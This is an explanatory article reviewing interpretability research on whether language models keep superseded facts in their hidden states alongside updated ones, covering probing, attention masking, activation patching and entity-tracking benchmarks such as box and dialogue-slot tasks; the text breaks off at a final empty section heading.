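# Whether superseded facts persist alongside updated ones in language model representations

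## What does it mean for a superseded fact to persist in a language model?

A superseded fact is one that held until something later changed it. A simple example is the text "The key is in the drawer. Ana moves the key to the jar. Where is the key?" The key's location has an old value, the drawer, and a current value, the jar, and Ana's move is the update. A language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting its next piece, should answer "the jar", and current models do on a text this short. But the correct answer doesn't show whether the old value persists inside the model. The model may have replaced the old location with the new one, or it may hold both and select one when asked, in which case it could select the wrong one.

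Engineers can also update a fact by editing a model's weights (the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same from one conversation to the next) or by training the model further on newer text. In all these cases, saying that the old fact "persists" can mean several claims that need different evidence. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model processes text.

### From tokens to an answer

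The transformer is the dominant design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model like Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in its 70B sibling. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer adds to this vector and does not overwrite it, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

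$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each position separately. The running sum through the layers is the residual stream.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. At every layer, the model computes three more vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition that the query encodes what information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that position contributes. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far,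 turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the value vectors in those proportions. At the question mark in Ana's story, the query may match the key vectors at "drawer" and at "jar", and the weights determine how much each position's value vector contributes. (These terms are standard and have nothing to do with Ana's key or the value of a fact.) The model stores the key and value vectors of all past tokens in a cache so that it can reuse them for later tokens instead of recomputing them.

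### Why some trace of the drawer must remain

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The hidden state at any position therefore depends only on the text up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. The state at "drawer" is the same whether Ana then moves the key to the jar or leaves it alone. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), a study of how models handle changing requests in dialogue, makes the same point about mention sites, the places where a speaker states a value. Because of this design, we should expect to find a trace of "drawer" at its own position.

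There are exceptions. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes updating earlier tokens' keys with information from later tokens. In models with bidirectional attention, including some diffusion language models, each new token changes the keys and values at every position, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains. Some systems also delete cached tokens to save memory, and Laus and colleagues list several methods that use attention-based scores to choose which tokens to drop. If such a method drops "drawer", the trace at the mention site is lost, but anything later tokens had already copied from it remains.

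In one sense, the drawer must also leave a trace at the end of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for practically all settings of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. Replacing "drawer" with "cupboard" therefore changes the final state, if only slightly. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, around five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. But the final state contains every other word of the prompt in the same sense, so it is almost uninformative to say that the drawer is in there. The closest pair of states in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, and the theorem does not imply that the rest of the model can use such a small difference. A useful claim about persistence should include how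 easily one can recover the old value, and at which position.

### What the design leaves open

The cache holds a state for "drawer" and a state for "jar". The architecture does not determine which of them the model uses when processing later text, as Ding (2026) argues in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, a study of sentences and statements that later words override. When the model processes "jar", attention may bring in information about the drawer, so that the state there encodes something like "key here now, drawer before". Or the tokens of the second sentence may carry no information about the drawer. Dokme and Heck add that a model could assemble the current value of each fact at the decision site, the last position before it produces an answer or an action. Such a model could leave the drawer state unused in the cache for the rest of the conversation.

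An old fact can therefore survive at its mention site, at later positions up to and including the decision site, or in the weights. The weights can hold an outdated fact from the training data, such as who led a large company before it appointed someone new, but not the fact about Ana's key, which was never in that data. Geva and colleagues traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall facts stored in the weights. As the model processes a name, early feed-forward blocks add associated attributes to the hidden state at the name's last token, and attention in higher layers then extracts the requested one. So a fact in the weights reappears in the hidden states each time the model processes its subject's name.

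Causal attention does not guarantee that a superseded fact persists after a weight edit or further training. Either can change the weights that encode the old fact, so it might erase the fact completely. Either might also leave part of the fact intact because, as Barez and colleagues point out, transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components. The only way to find out whether the old fact persists after either kind of update is to measure it.

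### Three claims

The drawer is *readable* at a position if a simple classifier can recover it from the hidden states there clearly better than both chance and a control classifier. It is *influential* if removing or replacing the information about it changes the model's output. The model *takes it to be true now* if it represents the drawer as the key's current location, rather than just as a place that the text mentioned or where the key used to be.

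None of these implies the next. "Drawer" may be readable only as a leftover of earlier processing that no later step uses. If it does influence the output, that need not be a mistake, because the correct answer to "Where was the key at first?" depends on it. The old value can also take a little probability away from "jar" without changing the answer. Its influence can even make a model less likely to give the outdated answer. Ding gave nine models statements followed by an explicit correction, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, became less likely to give the overridden value than it was after a control text that used the same word about something else. The old value clearly influenced that model, although the model clearly did not treat it as current.

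### Probes

A probe is the usual test of readability. For the key story, a researcher would write a few thousand versions with different containers, run the model on each, and save the hidden state $h$ at one position, such as the question mark. The researcher then trains a small classifier, typically of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the first container, and scores it on stories it has not seen. The score means little without a baseline. Dokme and Heck had some of their probes choose between two candidate values, so guessing gives 50%. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used 21 candidates, and with shuffled labels their probes gave the right one a probability of only 3 to 6%. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task in which the same kind of probe learns random labels, and they prefer simple probes, because a flexible one can compute the property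 itself when the model has not. A probe placed on the word "drawer" needs to do little more than recognise the word. If a probe recovers "drawer" at the decision site, however, information about the old value has reached that later position.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) noted that a good probe score is much easier to obtain than to interpret. Guo and colleagues studied dialogues in which a model wrongly answered with an old value. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at the answer position still gave the current value a probability of about 85% on average. We should expect the same gap between what a probe recovers and what the model outputs when the probe recovers the old value. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

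### Masking

Masking tests whether attention from one position to another affects the model's output by blocking that attention. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They set chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero, so one position receives nothing directly from the other. In the key story, one would block the positions after "drawer" from attending to it and see whether the probabilities of "drawer" and "jar" change.

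The result of blocking access to a superseded fact can depend on which positions are blocked. If only the decision site loses access, it may still get the content from tokens in between that have already copied it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, warns that blocking only the final position measures the effect of the direct route alone and misses what those tokens pass on. In six of Ding's nine models, blocking the answer's own access to an overridden statement left the statement's influence on the answer intact, while blocking access from every later position removed it. Running only the first test would have led to the wrong conclusion that the old statement was harmless.

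A second difficulty is that hiding the only occurrence of "drawer" should make "drawer" a less likely answer in almost any model, including one that handles the update perfectly. Dokme and Heck address this by masking the same value, at the same position, in two versions of a dialogue, one where the value still holds and one where a closing remark has replaced it. They also mask random spans of equal length to rule out the general effect of losing text. The relevant result is the difference between these conditions.

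### Activation patching

Patching replaces information instead of hiding it, as masking does. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies the hidden states at chosen positions from one run into the other, lets that run finish, and measures how the output changes. For example, one could replace the states at "drawer" in the original story with the states at "cupboard" from an otherwise identical story. If the probability of answering "cupboard" rises, the content at that position affects the answer.

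Ding used the method to separate an old interpretation from the words that produced it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer looks like the object of "hunted" until "ran" shows otherwise. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as an object, by an average of 0.72 nats across 22 models (a nat is a unit of log-probability, and 0.72 nats roughly doubles the odds). To find the source of the effect, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with states of the same words from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is never an object. About 37% of the effect remained across the nine models patched, and almost none remained in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the effect about as large as before. The models were therefore processing later text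 using states they had computed before the correction. Because the patch also carries over any other differences the comma makes, Ding ran the same replacement on sentences with a verb that cannot take an object and subtracted the result.

Patching can also test whether the information a probe reads affects the model's answer. Researchers copy only the part of the hidden state that the probe uses from one run into another, and if the answer changes to match, that information influences it. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because another copy of the information elsewhere in the model may be determining the answer.

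### Evidence that a model takes the old value to be true now

One wrong answer is not enough to support the third claim, because a model can answer "drawer" through a one-off error. The behavioural evidence would be stronger if the model answered "drawer" under many phrasings of the question and acted accordingly, for instance by sending a robot to the drawer. This test does not require deciding whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

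Evidence inside the model would be a signal that separates current values from superseded ones when everything else is equal. Dokme and Heck looked for this signal at the decision site, using pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue. Their probe did little better than guessing. Yet their best model, a 70B Llama, chose correctly in both members of 72% of the pairs, so it could evidently make a distinction that the probe missed. General truth probes do not easily solve this problem. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a published truth probe and found that the features best aligned with it need not drive the model's behaviour. Convincing evidence would require a signal that tracks whether a value is current across different wordings, and an intervention on that signal that switches the answer from "jar"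 to "drawer".

A probe's result also depends on the position where it is applied. The state at "drawer" in the first sentence comes before Ana's move, so it cannot encode that the key has gone. A truth probe applied there will give the same output with or without the update. If the model encodes that the drawer is out of date, it must do so at a later position.

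## Do models keep a running record of the world as a story changes it?

Someone listening to Ana's story could keep a list of where things are and correct it after each sentence. When Ana moves the key, its entry changes from "drawer" to "jar". A language model might do something similar, with hidden states late in the text that encode the current location of every object. Or it might keep no list and search back through the text only when a question arrives. If it searches, the superseded location and the current one are both candidates for each answer, and the model needs some way to reject the superseded one. For the models researchers have examined most closely, the evidence favours the search, although a newer model appears to carry forward some information about the state of the world.

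### Beakers and text games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, made an early case that language models keep a running record of the world a text describes. They studied BART and T5, models in which an encoder processes the whole input before a decoder generates the output. One of their two test domains, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Li and colleagues trained the models to predict the next instruction and froze the weights. They then fitted a linear probe that used the hidden states of each beaker's opening description to predict the beaker's contents after the latest instruction. This can work only because the encoders use bidirectional attention, which lets the states at "2 green" reflect a later instruction to empty the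 beaker.

The probe recovered the exact contents of about 75% of beakers with either model. In TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, a similar probe got every tested property and relation right for 95.2% of entities with BART and 96.9% with T5. The probes recovered complete states much less often. Even with T5, which did better than BART, they got all the beakers right in only 14.3% of Alchemy states and every fact right in 53.8% of TextWorld states.

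Li and colleagues also tested whether these hidden states influence the output. They wrote two texts with the same opening, then had the first beaker drained in one text and the second beaker drained in the other. They copied the encoded description of the second beaker from the model's run on the second text into its run on the first. Neither text left both beakers empty, but with the mixed states, T5 generated a next instruction that fitted two empty beakers 75.4% of the time. With the unmixed states from the two texts, it did so 37.9% and 29.1% of the time. BART showed the same effect at lower rates.

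Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed these results and found much weaker support for tracking. An Alchemy instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers that Li and colleagues probed still had their original contents. A probe that always repeats the opening description is right about those. Many other beakers ended up empty after an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker", which is enough to determine the answer without any of the earlier text. Only 12.4% of cases required combining the opening description with later changes. The probe was right in 3.1% of those cases and 86.8% of the rest.

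The TextWorld figures have a similar weakness, since a baseline that ignores the story and gives the most common answer from the training data scores 88.5%. In the swap experiment, every copied description came from a text in which the beaker was drained, so the copied states may have carried a trace of the word "drain" rather than the beaker's contents. The unchanged beakers can't show whether superseded facts persist, because their old and current values are the same.

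### The box benchmark

Kim and Schuster built a benchmark that closes these shortcuts. It has seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects from a list of 100, and up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. No operation empties a whole box, since that would let a model ignore everything before it. An item in this format looks like this:

> Box 0 contains the rope, Box 1 contains the cake and the coin, Box 2 contains the shoe, Box 3 contains the drum, Box 4 contains the letter and the magnet, Box 5 contains the plate, Box 6 contains the wig. Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 4. Put the camera into Box 2. Remove the letter from Box 4. Move the drum from Box 3 to Box 0. Box 4 contains ___

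The correct completion is "the magnet and the coin", in either order. A model has to combine the opening description of Box 4 with two of the operations and disregard the other two. "The letter and the magnet" are the superseded contents. An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

Most of the models Kim and Schuster tested in 2023 failed. Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description whatever came after it, which is the simplest form of the old-value error. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently beat a baseline that guesses among objects mentioned with the box. It was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on large amounts of code, and Kim and Schuster speculated that following variables through a program helps a model learn to track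 objects. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), a follow-up with Toshniwal, supported the link with code.

Later models do better. Llama-3.1-70B, given two worked examples, gets 91% of boxes right after one operation and 57% after seven. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model updated a record as it read or worked out the answer at the end.

### What the final token encodes

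In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B on box items reworded so that each sentence names the object before the box ("The rope is in Box 0"). Each item ended with a phrase like "Box 4 contains the", so the next token had to be an object. They probed the hidden state at that final "the", the decision site.

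They trained three sets of probes, each with one probe per object:

- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes the object is in, or that it is in none. In the item above, the right answers include Box 0 for the rope and no box for the letter.
- Local probes predict only whether the object is in the box that the question names.
- Mention probes predict whether the text mentions the object at all.

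Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given item, which makes "not present" an easy guess. Tang and colleagues therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone, where chance is about 0.12. For CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The mention probes also did well. So the final state encodes which objects the text has mentioned, including ones since removed, and to some extent which of them are in the queried box. A linear probe could not recover the locations of the other objects from that state. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

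The 0.9 accuracy is only slightly above the roughly 0.85 that a probe would score by always answering "no", because with seven boxes, most mentioned objects are not in the queried one. It is more informative that the local probes detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and that 57% of their positive answers were correct.

Tang and colleagues also trained similar probes at the box number in each operation, such as the "4" in "Remove the letter from Box 4". By that point, a model with a running record should have updated the contents of Box 4. These probes detected 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive answers were correct. The contents of a box therefore become much easier to read once a question has named it, as expected if the model searches for them at the end. However, the researchers trained the probes at the operations only on the last layer, so the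 probes could have missed a record in the middle layers. They also trained probes to test whether the model accumulates removals from one operation to the next, and these did little better than chance.

The model could still work through the story at the final token, updating the box's contents one layer after another. For Box 4, it would start with the letter and the magnet, add the coin, then take out the letter. If so, probes for the original contents should do best in lower layers and probes for the later contents in higher ones. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state of the queried box and found no such order. Accuracy for earlier and final contents rose around the same layers, which suggests that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel. The probes for earlier contents had some success, but this is weak evidence that the model represents the old contents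 separately from the current ones. An operation changes only an object or two, so a box's old and current contents overlap, and a probe can get much of the old state right by reading the current one.

### How a model removes an object

Gathering statements in parallel is enough when a story only adds things. Tang and colleagues traced which attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) matter when a box has one object from the opening description and another from a "Put" sentence. The model handles both objects in much the same way. Some heads link the object to its box number within the sentence. Others, active at the end, use the object's position in the text to find it and copy it into the answer, which is a kind of lookback. The same directions of the residual stream also carry the position information in both cases. A "Put" sentence thus adds a second item for the model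 to fetch and leaves the first unchanged.

Removal is harder, because the opening description still places the letter in Box 4 and the cached states for that sentence cannot change. Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without a "Remove" sentence. With the sentence present, the scores of most mentioned objects went up, but the removed object's score went up least, so it dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question. So the suppression seems to apply to the object wherever it is. The original benchmark cannot reveal this shortcut, because each object exists only once and a removed object is never in any box.

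To locate the signal, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify every pair of object and box as nonexistent, existing or removed. In a sentence like "Remove the letter from Box 4", the probes could read the removal at both "letter" and "4". They then erased the directions that the probes relied on, one token and one layer at a time. Erasing them at "letter" in an early layer made the model include the letter in its answer again. Erasing them at "4" had no such effect, nor did several stronger interventions there, so the model's answer depended on the removal information at "letter" but not at "4".

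They call the influential signal a remove tag. It is attached to the object rather than to the object-box pair, so it suppresses the object everywhere.

The old fact seems to survive the removal. The model linked the letter to Box 4 while reading the opening description, and the tag only keeps the letter out of the answer. But the "Remove" sentence also mentions the letter next to Box 4, and may itself promote the letter once the tag is gone. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two mentions causes the letter to reappear.

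The rest of the mechanism is still unclear. Tang and colleagues tested whether the final token receives information about the removal through position, as it does for additions, but this explained at most about 15% of cases. They found the same general suppression in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they compared, including some without code in their pretraining.

### Three predicted failures

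A tag that attaches to an object alone should cause mistakes when the text links the same object name to two boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 items for each of three such situations. In the first, an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0, although the hat is in Box 3, and the question is about Box 3. In the second, Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, the pill in Box 0 is removed, and the question is about Box 3. In the third, the peach is moved from Box 1 to Box 0, and the question is about Box 0. The correct answer always includes the object.

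The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag at the single layer where this worked best brought the object back in those failed items.

| Situation | Left out, CodeLlama-13B | Left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that lacks the object | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same object in two boxes | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
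| Object removed, then put into another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

CodeLlama-13B is generally poor at tracking what boxes contain. Without worked examples, it gives the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time after one operation, so some of its failures may have nothing to do with the tag. The repairs are better evidence of the tag's role, because erasing the tag restored the object in most failed items in the first two situations, for both models.

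The situation with the two pills is a more convincing test than the one with the hat. An instruction to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it is odd, and a sensible reader might conclude that the writer got the box number wrong and that the hat is gone. A wrong answer about the pills can't be explained by a similar reading.

The peach is closest to an ordinary update because a later statement overrules its removal. In CodeLlama-13B, the overruled removal still kept the peach out of the answer in 62% of items, so an outdated event suppressed a fact that is now true. Erasing the tag fixed only 24% of these failures, probably because the model also has to work out which operation came last, as Tang and colleagues suggest. Llama-3.1-70B almost never made this mistake. Either it takes the order of the two operations into account, or the later "Put" outweighs the tag. Its 50% repair rate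 means little because the model failed on only 1% of 300 items, or about three.

### A decoder that does the tracking itself

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) at first appears to show the opposite. Liu used bAbI, a set of synthetic stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although this is never stated. Liu ran Qwen2.5-7B on these stories and tried to recover every object's location from one middle layer's hidden state at the full stop of each sentence. A linear probe identified 42.0% of locations correctly and never got a whole story right. A more elaborate decoder using the same hidden states identified 98.1% correctly and got every location right in 82.8% of stories.

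The second decoder doesn't predict object locations directly. One part of it predicts where each person is, another predicts who is holding each object, and a fixed rule combines them:

$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_t(H_t) & \text{if someone holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

Here $O_t$ is the object's location after sentence $t$, $H_t$ is the person holding it, and $P_t(H_t)$ is that person's location. The parts that track people and holders are conditional random fields, which find the most plausible sequence of states for the whole story. They score how well each state fits its sentence and how plausible each transition between states is. The hidden state adjusts both scores, so the decoder can learn to change Mary's location when a sentence describes her moving and keep it the same otherwise.

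The decoder keeps its own running record. Even if the hidden state at the end of a sentence encoded only that Mary went to the garden, the decoder could place the football there too, because it has already recorded that Mary is holding the football and the rule moves the football with her.

Liu's comparisons show how much this memory contributes. When the decoder treated each sentence separately, accuracy was 46.2%, even with the rule. Adding a fixed tendency for things to stay where they are raised accuracy to 67.4%, and letting each sentence determine whether a state should change raised it to 98.1%.

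As a control, Liu replaced the hidden states with the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that its tokens have before the first layer. These contain no information about earlier sentences, yet the decoder scored 98.5%, compared with 98.1% using hidden states. The 98.1% is therefore no evidence that Qwen2.5-7B tracks anything, and Liu acknowledges that it doesn't establish this. Liu also ran a version of the decoder that used only the sentences so far, which scored 97.3%. This version couldn't get help from later sentences, but it still had the decoder's memory and rule.

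The 42.0% figure is more informative about the model, and it is consistent with the weak performance of Tang and colleagues' global probes. A small neural network, reading one hidden state at a time, located even the people only 50.9% of the time, so the difficulty goes beyond working out that a carried football moves with its carrier. Liu's main tests used one layer and one token per sentence, so they could have missed a record spread over several tokens.

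### Changing the state without changing the text

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested for a running record by intervening on hidden states instead of reading them. The paper is mostly about how far models can count identical items, but one experiment tracks moving objects. Three to five objects start at named locations, and lines such as "Swap the objects in B and C" move them. The model, Gemma-4-26B, then has to give an object's location without writing out its reasoning first.

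The experiment used pairs of histories with two swaps each. The second swap was the same in both, but the first was different, so the objects ended up in different places. For instance, one history might swap A and B and then B and C, while the other swaps A and C and then B and C. Dai and Fan copied the hidden states for the line describing the second swap (twelve or thirteen tokens, from layer 8 upwards) from one history's run into the other's. The line's wording was identical in both, and the earlier positions kept their own states. If the copied states encoded only the second swap, copying them should have made no difference.

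Transplanting the donor's states for the last line made the model more likely to give the donor's location. It did so in 28 to 59% of questions about objects whose locations differed between the two histories, depending on the number of objects and the type of donor. In a sham version, where Dai and Fan wrote the recipient's own states back, the model gave the donor's location by mistake in 13 to 39% of questions. The effect was clearest with three objects and a different first swap (56% against 16%) and weakest with four objects and a donor that left the first swap out (47% against 39%). When the donor's entire cache was transplanted, the model gave the donor's location in 65 to 92% of questions, so the last line carries only part of what determines the answer.

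The model could still read the original text. When Dai and Fan asked it which locations were named in the first swap, it answered correctly in all 48 histories of every condition. An earlier version of the experiment had failed this check. In that version, the histories differed in the last swap, and the transplant covered the line describing that swap. All 144 affected objects moved, but the model also misreported the last swap in all 48 histories. Dai and Fan discarded that version because the transplant had replaced the text as well as its consequences.

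The result seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found almost no accumulated state at the operations. The difference is most likely due to the task. "Remove the letter from Box 4" names the letter, so a model can collect every sentence about the letter or Box 4 at the end. "Swap the objects in B and C" doesn't name any object, so its effect on a particular object depends on what earlier lines put in B and C. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes incremental tracking unnecessary. They contrast their results with other researchers' finding that small models fine-tuned on rearrangement tasks did combine updates layer by layer.

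Kim and Schuster had already found that operations of this sort are harder. When they included instructions to move the contents of one box to another without listing those contents, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as operations accumulated. A T5 model they had fine-tuned on such items made almost all its mistakes on the operations that depended on context.

The methods also differ. A linear probe on one token in the last layer can miss information that a transplant of a dozen tokens across more than twenty layers would move. Gemma-4-26B is also newer than any model Tang and colleagues studied. Neither study included the other's task, so how much each difference contributes is unknown, but both sets of results can be right.

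The transplant also doesn't show that Gemma-4-26B keeps a complete record. The states of the second line may encode only which objects were in B and C before they changed places, or even only which swap came before, with the model working out the consequences later. Transplanting either kind of information could shift the answers. Whatever the model does carry forward also quickly becomes unreliable as swaps are added. It located the moved object correctly every time after one swap, in 88 to 94% of histories after two, and in 60 to 75% after three. It could still repeat the last swap correctly every time.

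The transplant had almost no effect when the model reasoned in writing before answering. Dai and Fan tested this on 40 histories in which the transplant had changed the answer. The model wrote out the starting positions, applied both swaps in order and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 complete replies. Models don't always reason in this order. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes written solutions that collect the updates for each entity separately and work through them out of sequence, similar to the search at the end that Tang and colleagues infer from hidden states. In Dai and Fan's experiment, the model could rebuild the current locations because the superseded starting positions were still in the text.

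## Can the old value still be read from the model's internal states after an update?

After an update, a linear probe can usually recover the old value at the position where the text stated it, and the design of a transformer nearly guarantees this. No experiment has yet shown convincingly that a later position holds both the old value and the information that it is out of date, which is harder to establish.

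### Probing dialogues in which a customer changes a request

Dokme and Heck made the most direct measurements, using conversations between a customer and a booking assistant from two public collections, MultiWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD). A customer might ask for a restaurant in the north and later decide on the centre. A detail the assistant must track, such as the area, is called a slot. Here "north" is the slot's old value and "centre" is its current value. They tested eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and probed each at a single layer, chosen in advance, about 70% of the way through the network.

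For SGD, the probes were trained on 458 slot changes and tested on 304 changes from other dialogues. Each probe had to choose between the slot's old and new values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The MultiWOZ task was harder because the probe had to pick the right value from all the values the slot can take. Positions were compared on the same 3,255 MultiWOZ cases, in which the customer had stated the value exactly three turns before the decision site.

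| Dataset | What the probe must identify | Where it reads | Accuracy across the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | The old value | Its own mention | 86.8–89.8% |
| SGD | The new value | Its own mention | 88.5–94.1% |
| SGD | Which of the two is current | Decision site | 47.7–57.6% |
| MultiWOZ | The exact value | Its own mention | 96.1–99.3% |
| MultiWOZ | The exact value | Decision site | 18.2–31.3% |
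| MultiWOZ | The exact value | Just after the slot's name | 61.8–94.2% |

Probes on the hidden state at the decision site recover the type of service under discussion and, less reliably, which slots the customer has filled, but they mostly fail to recover the values. For the last row of the table, Dokme and Heck appended the slot's name to the text, in a form like "domain: restaurant; area:", and trained the same kind of probe at the new final token, only a few tokens later. This probe recovered most of the values.

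### Storage at the mention, retrieval on demand

The simplest explanation is that the model keeps each value at the position where it was mentioned and copies it forward only when the next token depends on it. Before the slot's name appears, the model could write about any of several slots next. Once the name appears, attention can locate the matching mention. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when a question named a box. On this account, the old value survives because its mention is still in the context, and the model has to select between the old and new mentions each time it needs the slot.

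The results don't fit this account perfectly. The 18 to 31% accuracy is low, but it is well above the 2% or so that probes scored on the decision site's states before the first layer in the four models checked. Some information about values therefore reaches the decision site before the slot's name does. Supplying the name also helps some values much more than others. In Qwen2.5-7B, values from a short fixed list, such as a price range, became readable 82 to 98% of the time, but names, times and booking numbers only 3 to 36% of the time. The model may assemble those piece by piece as it writes them, or encode them in a form that a linear probe misses.

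The reported accuracy pools current and superseded values across the 3,255 cases. It shows that a value stated earlier becomes readable when its slot is named, but not whether this holds for superseded values. If few of the values had been superseded, a model that retrieved only current values would score about as well as one that retrieved both.

### What success at the mention can show

Later text can't change the state at "north", so the accuracy of 87 to 90% isn't evidence of how the model handled the update. The slightly higher accuracy for new values isn't evidence that old ones fade, either. It must have another cause, such as how customers phrase first requests and corrections, and with 304 test cases it could partly be chance.

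Probes trained on either first or second mentions still scored 79 to 88% on the other kind, so they had evidently learned to read the value itself and not just some feature specific to one kind of mention. The old value therefore remains available in a form much like that of the new one, and later tokens can attend to either. Masking experiments by Dokme and Heck indicate that the old mention can still affect the output.

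### What failure at the decision site can show

The near-chance result at the decision site is weak evidence that the model doesn't mark which value is current, because the SGD probes had only 458 slot changes to train on and the collection's changes cover 74 different slots. In four of the eight models, the probe beat chance by a small but statistically detectable margin.

Dokme and Heck ran a more controlled test, using paired dialogues that differ only in a final cue. In half of the 960 test items, the current value was not the one mentioned last, so a probe could not succeed by detecting recency alone. Linear probes scored 51 to 59%. Small neural networks did no better on the four models where Dokme and Heck tried them, so the low scores are probably not mainly due to the probes being linear.

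The larger models often chose the right value on these items even when the probe did not. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 82% of the items that the probe got wrong and 86% of those that it got right. For Qwen2.5-72B, both figures were about 76%. The probe's success was almost unrelated to the model's, which suggests that the probe was not reading the information that the model used. That information may lie at other positions, or it may form only as the model begins to write the value.

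Dokme and Heck's probes for current status all read the decision site, which comes before the slot's name. The values become readable just after the name, so a natural next experiment would be to look for current status there.

The smallest models may have had little for the probe to detect. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly in both members of only 2.7% of the pairs. In about four fifths of the pairs, it favoured the same value both times, regardless of the cue. A probe score near 50% can therefore occur both when a model mostly ignores the update and when it usually handles it correctly.

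A more powerful probe might not resolve this, because it could do the tracking itself, as Liu's decoder did. A small transformer that combined hidden states from a whole story, without that decoder's fixed rule, still raised accuracy on object locations from 42.0% to as much as 77.5%.

Slots avoid the overlap between old and current contents that weakens the box experiments, because a slot normally has one value at a time. But if customers who settle on an expensive restaurant usually began by asking for a moderately priced one, a probe could still predict the old value from the new one, so the two values have to be independent in the test data.

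### A test for two values at one position

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model holds both of the key's locations in the hidden state $h$ at the full stop after "Ana moves the key to the jar." One simple form this could take is

$$h = A\,e_{\text{now}} + B\,e_{\text{before}} + r$$

Here $e_{\text{now}}$ and $e_{\text{before}}$ are vectors that stand for the jar and the drawer, $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, and $r$ is everything else in the state. If $A$ and $B$ differ, the state can be different for "jar now, drawer before" and "drawer now, jar before". If $A$ and $B$ are the same, swapping the two containers leaves $Ae_{\text{now}} + Be_{\text{before}}$ unchanged, so this part of the state encodes only that both containers are involved.

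To find out, the researcher would choose the two containers independently at random and train two probes at the same position, one for the key's current location and one for its previous location. The test stories should use new wordings, and some should mention the current location first, as in "The key is in the jar. Before Ana moved it, it was in the drawer." Otherwise the probes might learn the order of mention instead of which location is current. Control stories should put a different object in each container, to check that the probes track the history of one key and not just any two containers in the text.

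If both probes succeed, the next step is to exchange the two components of $h$ while blocking later tokens from attending to the original mentions. The answer to "Where is the key?" should change to the drawer, and the answer to "Where was it before?" to the jar. That result would show that the model holds both values at that position, each marked by its status, and uses them. If only the probe for the current location works, the old value may remain at the tokens that mention it without being part of the later state.

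### Two structures in the same set of states

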